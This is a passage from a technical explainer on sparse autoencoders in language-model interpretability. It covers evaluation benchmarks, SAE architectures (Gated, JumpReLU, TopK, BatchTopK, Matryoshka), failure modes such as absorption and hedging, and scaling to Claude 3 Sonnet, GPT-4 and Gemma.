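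It is less clear how much of the layer the latents explain. Replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest SAE preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the share of the layer they understand, because some latents may not be interpretable and each further gain probably takes more and more latents. As a control, they shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents were for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

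In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, reported that the main results held up on another one-layer model. He also found that more than half of his latents fired very rarely, and that nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

The paper mainly claimed that SAEs can extract units much more monosemantic than neurons, and for this model the evidence is good. It left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. Bricken and colleagues were optimistic about larger models. They thought much of the remaining work was becoming an engineering problem, though a hard one, since an SAE with 100 latents per neuron on a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters.

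### Feature splitting

With 512 latents, one latent covered all base64 text. With 4,096, three latents covered it, and with 16,384, many did. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 latents, one fires mostly on letters and another on digits. The digit latent is much less likely to predict another digit, which is correct because the model's tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third latent puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. They had not expected a one-layer model to distinguish base64 that encodes text from other base64, which makes this an early case of an SAE revealing something that nobody had thought to look for.

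Other splits are harder to judge. One of the larger SAEs had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. Perhaps the model has that many closely related features, which a small SAE summarises and a larger one represents in more detail. Or perhaps the model represents "the" and mathematics separately, and the sparsity penalty favours a single latent for the combination, as it favoured "red circle" in the synthetic experiments. Bricken and colleagues think the model has at least some of these combined features. If it only added a direction for "the" to a direction for physics, it would predict a blend of words that follow "the" and words common in physics, whereas a combined feature could pick out nouns that follow "the" in physics. This argument explains why a model would benefit from combined features, but does not show that it has a hundred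 of them.

Either way, the number of latents for a topic depends on the size of the SAE, so we can't use it to tell how many features the model has. Splitting also makes scoring harder, because if an SAE spreads a known concept over several latents, no single latent will match it well.

### Chess and Othello

That complication matters in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which had a long list of known concepts to check. The paper used two eight-layer transformers with 512-dimensional residual streams, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Both models receive only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the position of the pieces from their activations. A concept here is a fact such as "there is a knight on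 f3". Chess has 768 of these (twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128 (two colours on 64 squares).

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 SAEs per game and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they took the F1 score of the latent that best detects each fact and averaged these scores over all the facts. For board reconstruction, they used one set of 1,000 games to find every latent that is at least 95% precise for some fact. They then predicted, on another 1,000 games, that a fact holds whenever any of its precise latents is active, and computed the F1 of the resulting board.

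| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs can be good at reconstruction and poor at coverage if several latents each detect only some of the cases where a fact is true. Suppose three latents fire only when a knight is on f3, but each detects a different 30% of the cases. The best of them has an F1 of 0.46, while the three together detect 90% of the cases and reach 0.95. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the Othello results. An SAE with low coverage can therefore still contain most of the information, though it will disappoint anyone who hopes to find one latent per concept.

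The reconstruction scores are better evidence of missing information, and in chess the SAEs score considerably lower than the probes. Part of this gap may come from the rule, which ignores any latent that is less than 95% precise. The probes also had the advantage of labels, as in SynthSAEBench. The comparison with random weights shows that most of the SAEs' success depends on what the models learned, though coverage for Othello was still 0.27 with random weights. Coverage does not start from zero because even a detector that is always on gets an F1 of 0.4 for any fact that is true a quarter of the time.

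Having a known answer also showed that the usual measurements missed important differences between SAEs. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good by L0 and by how well the model predicted moves from the reconstruction, but the larger ones did better on both board scores. The usual measurements still had some value, since the best SAEs by the board scores were also among those with a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction.

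Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the facts themselves. They added some strategic ones for chess, such as pins, but a model might organise the board in ways no player would think of. A probe that finds the knight on f3 shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that the model uses "knight on f3" as a unit when it picks a move. If the model uses other units, an SAE could identify them correctly and still score badly.

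### Supervised dictionaries for a known mechanism

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, dealt with this problem by choosing a task whose mechanism was already fairly well understood. They returned to indirect object identification, this time in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced how this model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They found 26 attention heads that together detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The process depends on three attributes of the sentence: the name to be copied (Mary), the repeated name (John) and which of the two comes first.

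Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from these attributes with labels. The vector for Mary as the name to be copied is a difference of averages over many sentences:

$$u_{\text{copy}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb E[a \mid \text{copy}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb E[a]$$

They approximated every activation as the overall average plus three such vectors, one for each attribute. To change Mary to Vanessa, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the one for Vanessa. They compared this edit with inserting the activation that the model has when the sentence actually contains Vanessa. The two edits led to the same next token more than 80% of the time at every stage of the mechanism they tested. This was an easy test for the repeated name, because making no edit often gave the same token too. Unlike the chess probes, the other edits provide evidence that the model uses these concepts in roughly this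 form.

The experimenters then tested how closely the SAEs matched the supervised dictionary. For approximation, they replaced activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and checked whether the model could still do the task. For control, an algorithm removed and added a limited number of latents to bring the activation as close as possible to the desired one. It could choose different latents for each sentence, and the latents didn't have to be interpretable. For interpretability, the experimenters looked for latents that fire on recognisable sets of sentences, such as those containing a particular name.

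They also measured how much of the original activation an edit removed. An SAE could have a separate latent for every combination of two names and an order, about 93,000 with the 216 names in the data. It could then make any edit by swapping one latent, but the swap would replace everything at once and wouldn't show that the SAE had separated the attributes.

In the 2024 results, SAEs trained on sentences from the task approximated the activations somewhat less well than the supervised dictionary and gave limited control. SAEs trained on general web text did worse on both. Getting a noticeable effect often meant changing 32 or more of their latents, and some of those edits removed nearly the whole activation. They gave about as much control as SAEs trained on the task with decoder directions frozen at random values. Yet many latents in the web-text SAEs had clear interpretations that fitted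 the known roles of the attention heads, so having interpretable latents was evidently not enough to control the model.

The conclusion changed in a revised version published under the same title (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), which added two newer designs, TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. When trained on task sentences, both designs were competitive with the supervised dictionary, TopK especially, even with edits limited to two latents. So some of the earlier failure came from the plain ReLU design. But the TopK SAEs had favourable conditions, because they were trained only on task sentences and the experimenters set the number of active latents to three, to match the three attributes.

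An SAE for a large general model has to be trained on general text, before anyone knows which task it will be used for. The 2025 paper comes closest to this in a smaller test on a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The prompt mentions a child who loves an animal and a sport, such as cats and football, and ends with "really loved both". Supervised vectors could change the animal or the sport nearly as well as inserting the real activation. TopK SAEs trained on the model's general training text explained the activation variance well, but editing up to eight of their latents did not work as well as using the supervised vectors.

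Makelov and colleagues also found an SAE failure that they could not have detected without the labels. One attention head represents both the name to be copied and the repeated name, and both affect the answer to a similar degree. Across a wide range of settings, SAEs had reasonably accurate latents for up to 85% of the names to be copied but at most 10% of the repeated names. The supervised vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the vectors for the names to be copied, more latents for the repeated names appeared. An SAE can therefore miss a feature that the model uses just because another feature in the same activation has a longer vector.

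The order of the names caused a different problem. It has only two values, but the SAEs split it across ten or more latents, each active on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common. The researchers could not find an interpretation for these latents, as they had for the base64 ones. In a toy model with two clusters of data, they showed that an SAE with enough latents can get a lower loss by splitting the clusters arbitrarily than by giving each cluster one latent. More training data would not fix this, because the problem comes from the loss function.

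This kind of test is hard to extend to larger models because building the supervised dictionary requires knowing which attributes matter. For indirect object identification, that knowledge came from a separate research project on a small model, and the test sentences followed only three templates. In additional tests, Makelov and colleagues reduced the work by examining a few attributes at one place in the model, but those tasks also used templates. For open-ended text, they suggest starting with large numbers of automatically generated candidate concept vectors.

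## Choosing an architecture and a sparsity level

Makelov and colleagues' results improved when they replaced the plain ReLU SAE with newer designs. Researchers have proposed many designs since 2024. To compare them, they usually train SAEs of each design at several sparsity levels, plot fidelity against L0, and prefer the design with the better curve. Fidelity means either explained variance or how little the language model's predictions worsen when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs all became popular because they did well in these comparisons.

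### Separating detection from strength

The first problem researchers tried to fix was shrinkage. The L1 penalty is meant only to limit how many latents are active, but it also weakens the active ones. With a coefficient of 1, for example, it lowers a lone feature from strength 2 to 1.5. Scaling the latents back up afterwards does not fully fix this, because the penalty can also distort the directions the SAE learns.

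Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder's job in two:

$$f_i = \mathbf 1\big[w_i\cdot(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b^{\text{gate}}_i>0\big]\times\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{r_i}\,w_i\cdot(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b^{\text{mag}}_i\big)$$

The left-hand factor, the gate, is 1 if the latent is active and 0 if not, and the right-hand factor sets its strength. Both factors use the same direction $w_i$, so the design adds only two parameters per latent. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's value before thresholding, not to the strength. Thresholding to 0 or 1 gives no gradient for training the gate, so the loss has an extra term that penalizes the error in reconstructing the activation from the gate's pre-threshold values alone.

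On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as plain ones for similar fidelity, and the shrinkage disappeared. Each training step of a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation, so the plain SAEs in the comparison had 50% more latents to compensate. In blind ratings of 342 latents, those from Gated SAEs scored slightly higher for interpretability, but the difference could be due to chance.

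JumpReLU SAEs reach the same end with a single encoder. If $z_i$ is the encoder's reading for latent $i$, the rule is

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta_i$ is a threshold that the SAE learns for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, also replaced the L1 penalty with $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. If a latent reconstructs a lone feature exactly, firing at strength $z$ removes $z^2$ of squared error and costs $\lambda$, so it is worth firing whenever $z$ is above $\sqrt\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the feature at strength 2 now comes out at 2.

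The threshold $\theta_i$ is hard to learn. For any one input, moving it slightly almost never changes which latents fire, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over many inputs does change, because a few readings always lie right at the threshold. The researchers estimate this average effect from the readings in a narrow window around $\theta_i$. Training then moves the threshold to the point where a borderline firing reduces the error by as much as it adds to the penalty.

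The researchers tested JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They were more faithful than Gated SAEs at the same L0 and at least as faithful as TopK SAEs. Human raters found all three about equally interpretable. The researchers called the design "a mild improvement", which seems fair for results from one model.

### Fixing the number of active latents

TopK removes the penalty altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the rule

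$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

which keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the others to zero. The main loss is just the squared error. Nobody has to search for a penalty coefficient that happens to give the desired L0, because $k$ is the L0.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested for shrinkage directly. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then looked for the latent strengths that best reconstructed each activation. In ReLU SAEs these strengths were higher on average than the encoder's, as shrinkage predicts, but in TopK SAEs there was no such bias. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so TopK SAEs must also have learned better directions or chosen their active latents better.

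TopK gives every token the same number of latents, $k$, however much content the token has. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed this rule by keeping the $nk$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs during training. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a batch has two tokens, the first with activations of 5, 4 and 3 and the second with 2, 0.4 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.4 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. In one trained SAE, the number of active latents per token ranged from 1 to more than 80.

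A latent's activity should not depend on which other texts are in the batch, so after training, one fixed threshold for all latents replaces the BatchTopK rule. The result is a JumpReLU SAE with a shared threshold, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the two designs as nearly equivalent. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level tested, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at $k = 16$. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs.

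Bussmann and colleagues did not measure interpretability, but expected it to match TopK's because the designs are so similar. The papers on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs did measure it, mainly to check that better reconstruction had not made the latents less interpretable. Gao and colleagues use an extreme case to show why the curve can mislead. An SAE with unlimited latents and $k = 1$ could have one latent for every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction and maximal sparsity but explain nothing about the model.

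### Dead latents

The most visible training fault is a latent that stops firing. It then adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient to revive it. Counting how often each latent fires identifies the dead ones, which are commonly defined as those with no activity in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in one large SAE on GPT-2 small. Dead latents waste computation and make the reconstruction considerably worse.

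Resampling, an early remedy, periodically gives dead latents new random weights. Anthropic then proposed "ghost grads", an extra loss that sends a training signal to dead latents. Google DeepMind found ghost grads worse than resampling at first, but competitive once it scaled the extra loss by the proportion of dead latents.

Gao and colleagues combined two other measures. They initialized each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction, and they added a loss called AuxK, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. The loss typically uses 512 dead latents at a time, has a weight of 1/32, and adds about 10% to the computation. In an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, only 7% of latents were dead at the end of training.

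### Absorption

Some latents look healthy but fail to fire on tokens they should detect. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how SAEs on Gemma 2 2B represent the first letter of a token. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and detected such tokens with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe recognised its first letter. Latent 1085 fired on "short" and its variants instead.

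The sparsity objective rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular features, $d_S$ and $d_{\text{short}}$, each with strength 1 when present. The SAE could give each feature its own latent, or it could let the "short" latent absorb the S direction:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| The S latent fires on | every S word | every S word except "short" |
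| The "short" latent's direction | $d_{\text{short}}$ | $(d_S+d_{\text{short}})/\sqrt2$ |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty on "short", with $\lambda = 1$ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The encoder can easily produce the gap. If the S latent's encoder direction is $d_S - d_{\text{short}}$, the latent's value is $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short" and 1 on other S words.

The "red circle" latents in the synthetic experiments arose from the same pressure, but there, merging could cause errors on samples containing only a shape or only a colour. Here, "short" can never appear without "starts with S", so the merged latent never causes any error, and more training data would not help. In a toy model with four perpendicular features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When one feature could fire only alongside another, the SAE learned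 exactly the arrangement in the right-hand column.

The researchers also tested whether latent 1085 carried first-letter information in Gemma. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly as the main latent. Setting it to zero on "short" reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. The effect vanished when the researchers first removed the S component from latent 1085's decoder direction.

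Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate it. It is hard to notice because the latent for words starting with S looks right in every example where it fires. Finding the gaps means checking the S words on which it fails to fire, which requires knowing in advance which words start with S. A latent for deception could have similar gaps, and it would be much harder to list the cases where it should fire.

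### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE to prevent absorption. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the full dictionary. The first $m$ latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, for every size $m$:

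$$\mathcal L = \sum_{m}\lVert a-\hat a_m\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the last term is the AuxK loss. Suppose a latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and a latent for the word "short" comes later. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "short" without the later latent, so its "starts with S" latent must fire on that word too. The later latent then only needs to add what is missing.

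The researchers trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes on Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. Explained variance was 70%, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and training took about 50% longer. The researchers accepted worse reconstruction in return for better latents, a tradeoff that the other four designs didn't involve.

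They saw the same benefit in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words. In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact alongside the specific ones.

The absorption figures are for first letters, which are easy to label, and the improvement may differ for other concepts. Nesting also does not make SAEs consistent with one another. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that different training runs and sparsity levels need not produce the same latents.

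### Hedging

When an SAE has too few latents and the features are correlated, minimizing reconstruction error can be enough to make it mix features in a latent, even without pressure toward sparsity. Chanin and colleagues named this feature hedging in 2025.

Suppose an SAE has a latent for feature 1 but none for feature 2. The features are perpendicular and have strength 1 when present. Feature 2 is present in 30% of inputs that contain feature 1 and in 10% of the others. When the latent fires, the reconstruction with the lowest average error is therefore $d_1 + 0.3d_2$. The decoder's constant offset already supplies $0.1d_2$ on every input, so the best direction for the latent is

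$$d_1 + 0.2\,d_2$$

Compared with a pure $d_1$, this lowers the average squared error on inputs with feature 1 from 0.25 to 0.21. If the features were independent, the two percentages would be equal and the unwanted part would disappear. If feature 2 were less common with feature 1 than without it, the latent would contain a negative amount of feature 2. In an actual SAE, hedging would appear as a small component of a feature that the latent shouldn't represent, and steering with that latent would add a little of that other feature.

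Giving feature 2 its own latent removes this incentive. But a wider SAE also has more room for specific latents that absorb general ones, so increasing the width reduces hedging at the risk of more absorption. The smallest dictionary inside a Matryoshka SAE is narrow by design, so it should be especially prone to hedging even though it resists absorption.

### Choosing L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued in another 2025 paper that the wrong number of active latents (L0) produces the wrong features, even though plots of fidelity against L0 make the choice look like a matter of taste. The effect can be worked out by hand for two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The table gives the squared error for the true directions and for a pair in which a blend of both features replaces $d_2$.

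| Features present | Share of inputs | Error with $d_1$ and $d_2$ | Error with $d_1$ and the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 2 | 20% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The wrong, blended pair reconstructs much better. If the limit rises to two, the true pair has no error while the blended pair still has an error of 0.1, so training favours the true pair.

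The limit $k$ can also be too high. As it approaches the dimension of the activation, an SAE can reconstruct well by using the directions of greatest variance on nearly every input, much like PCA. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this from about $k = 256$ on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. At $k = 512$, many latents fired on a large share of tokens and were noticeably harder to interpret. As $k$ increased, results on their test of whether single latents match known concepts improved at first and then got worse.

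The right L0 for a language model is unclear because nobody knows how many features are active on a typical token. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. As in SynthSAEBench, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. The best L0 also varied by letter, so the researchers warn against treating these ranges as optimal.

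Some evidence suggests that training at a low L0 makes the dictionary itself worse. Google DeepMind's team kept only the decoder directions of trained SAEs and searched separately for the best code for each input. Dictionaries from high-L0 SAEs were better than those from low-L0 SAEs even when the search could use only a few latents. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and reducing the number of active latents afterwards is sometimes better than training with a strong penalty. We would expect both results if a tight limit pushes blends into the dictionary, but neither experiment tested for blends directly.

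### High-frequency latents

Even at a sensible L0, a few latents may fire on a large share of tokens. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be hard to interpret. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' SAEs, they made up less than 0.06% of 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80. But 80 latents that each fire on 10% of tokens would account for an average of eight active latents per token, in SAEs with an L0 below 100.

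An L0 penalty does little to prevent this. The average L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so the penalty constrains only their mean. A thousand latents that each fire on 5% of tokens have an average L0 of 50, so they get the same penalty as 50 latents that always fire and 950 that never do.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, the penalty is proportional to

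$$\sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

The constant $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term starts to dominate. With $p_0$ at 10%, the penalty on a latent that fires on 1% of tokens is only a tenth larger than before, while the penalty on one that fires on half of them is six times as large. A purely quadratic penalty would be simpler, but it penalizes very rare latents too little and pulls all frequencies towards the mean.

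The new penalty removed most high-frequency latents and barely changed the rest of the frequency distribution. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Weighting each latent by how often it fires tended to raise the average interpretability score, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0.

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement, and they had not tried the SAEs on steering or probing. Some frequent latents may represent something real that nobody has interpreted yet. The penalty may also split one frequent, uninterpretable latent into several less frequent ones that are just as uninterpretable.

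## Training on large models: Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma Scope

Until 2024, the best evidence for SAEs came from small models, one of which had a single layer, and nobody had shown that the method would work on a model in commercial use. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. At about the same time, Gao and colleagues trained one on OpenAI's GPT-4. Outsiders could not easily build on the results because both models are proprietary. That summer, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models.

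### Choosing a place to train

A large model has dozens of layers, and an ordinary SAE reads the activations at only one place. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. The stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so training took less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. They also wanted to reduce what they call cross-layer superposition, in which several layers may each compute part of one feature. The residual stream at the midpoint contains the sum of the parts from earlier layers, but it lacks any parts that later layers compute.

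Gao and colleagues chose a later layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted one late enough to contain many features but not so late that it specialised in predicting the next token.

The SAEs for Sonnet and GPT-4 were trained on text somewhat different from what these models process in use. The Sonnet data resembled part of the model's pretraining data, with no images and no conversations in the format Anthropic uses to train its assistant. The GPT-4 SAE was trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues think may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear.

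### Scaling laws

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so at a fixed compute budget, an SAE with more latents must train for fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller SAEs with different numbers of latents and steps, and recorded the lowest loss at each budget. This loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same factor. The best numbers of latents and steps also followed power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. The researchers used these curves to set the training length of their largest SAE, and they extrapolated the learning rate in a similar way.

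This procedure finds the SAE with the lowest training loss, which is useful only if a low loss means a good SAE. The researchers had found that low-loss SAEs tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones, but they had "little confidence" that the measure was optimal. When they tried a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, the proxy metrics improved but the latents became less interpretable, for reasons they could not identify.

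They trained three SAEs of the plain ReLU type with an L1 penalty:

| Latents | Dead at the end of training | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The largest SAE had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Some latents counted as dead may just be rare, because a latent for something that occurs once in 30 million tokens would usually not activate in the test sample of 10 million. But OpenAI's team used the same test, and only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 SAE were dead. That left about 15 million live latents, more than in Anthropic's largest SAE, which had twice as many latents in total.

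Gao and colleagues also fitted a curve of the lowest error for each compute budget, but they call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. People train a language model for its predictions, so it makes sense to buy the best predictions the budget allows. They train an SAE for its latents, and a bigger dictionary can lower the reconstruction error just by offering more directions to choose from, as in the 100-dimensional synthetic test. So the OpenAI team also trained SAEs of various sizes until the error nearly stopped falling. For GPT-4 SAEs with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active, the fitted error was

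$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the share of the variation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so explained variance is $1 - L$. Working the formula out for two values of $k$ gives:

| Latents | Unexplained, $k = 32$ | Unexplained, $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% | 34% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
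| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

Each step down the table takes a great deal more compute and removes about six percentage points of error. The last row comes from the second term of the formula, which does not depend on $n$ and so sets a floor on the error for any given $k$. It was not obvious in advance that there would be a floor, but Gao and colleagues found that including one made the formula fit much better. They suggest that the activations may contain another kind of structure, or noise that no dictionary models well. Another kind of structure would count against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. The floor is an extrapolation, though, and lies below the error of every SAE in the table.

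Larger language models in the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced their error less. The number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so doubling the latents took about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expect the token requirement to eventually grow faster than this, because otherwise the number of tokens on which each latent can learn would shrink towards zero.

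### What the reconstruction loses

Gao and colleagues tested how much an SAE's reconstruction errors affect GPT-4's predictions, which explained variance does not measure. They replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent SAE, which they had trained on 40 billion tokens. GPT-4's predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

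An older way of reporting the same experiment makes the result look excellent by comparing the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the activations to zero. With invented losses of 2.00 normally, 2.18 with the reconstruction and 12.00 with zeros, the SAE recovers $(12 - 2.18)/(12 - 2) = 98.2\%$ of the loss, which is also the GPT-4 SAE's actual score. The score is high because zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed, so nearly any reconstruction does far better. Expressing the loss as compute gives a more natural sense of scale, since the last small improvements in a language model's loss take a lot of compute.

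The increase in loss also depends on where the SAE is placed. On Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the outputs of attention or MLP layers, although all of them left a similar share of the variance unexplained. Each layer contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output has little effect, while an error in the stream itself affects everything that follows. Anthropic and OpenAI had both trained their SAEs on the residual stream, where reconstruction errors raise the loss most.

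### How interpretable the latents are

In the one-layer model, a formula could estimate whether a string was Arabic or DNA. No formula can tell whether a text is about neuroscience, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, rate how well each piece of text fitted a latent's description. They used about 1,000 activations for each of four latents and a scale from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for text that the description cleanly identified.

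The four latents responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. When a latent was strongly active, the text matched its description well. Weaker activations were less specific, as in the one-layer model. The bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transport latent fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about which holes to pass a part through. The SAE might be imprecise, or the model might use weak activity to represent related ideas. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

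The researchers chose these four because they were easy to interpret. For a fairer comparison, they took 100 random latents from the smallest SAE and 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus described each one and then used the description to predict its activity on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents. For 82% of the latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so most latents were not just copies of neurons.

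Neurons are an easy baseline to beat, though, and sparse autoencoders' advantage over PCA and ICA had shrunk in the later layers of Pythia-70M. Templeton and colleagues tried one alternative on a few concepts. They subtracted the activation on an example without the concept from the activation on an example with it, then looked at the text that most activated the resulting direction. They could not interpret any of these directions, but they used only one or two examples of each kind, and they acknowledge that the alternatives may do as well or better with more data.

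The results for GPT-4 were less favourable. Gao and colleagues write that many of the random activations they inspected, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". This is compatible with the Sonnet results. Random activations include weak ones, which were the least specific in Sonnet too, and latents can be more interpretable than neurons on average even if many are hard to interpret.

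### Abstraction

Some of the Sonnet latents respond to more than particular words. One latent fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program, and on the same bug in C and Scheme programs. It did not fire on "turn rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general detector of spelling mistakes. It did fire on division by zero, on a function call with an invalid argument, and on many other programming errors in the dataset. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though they suspect that many other latents also represent errors.

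Another latent fired on the names of functions that perform addition. If a program defined `bar` as a function that adds two numbers, the latent fired on later uses of `bar`. It also fired when `bar` called another function that did the adding, but not when that other function multiplied, so it was matching more than the plus sign.

Many latents worked across languages. The researchers gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every example they show, the bridge latent, later used in the public demonstration Golden Gate Claude, had the highest average activity of any latent. Programming languages were a partial exception. Latents for Python syntax often worked on related languages such as Java but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. The code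 error latent was the only one the researchers had found to work so broadly across programming languages.

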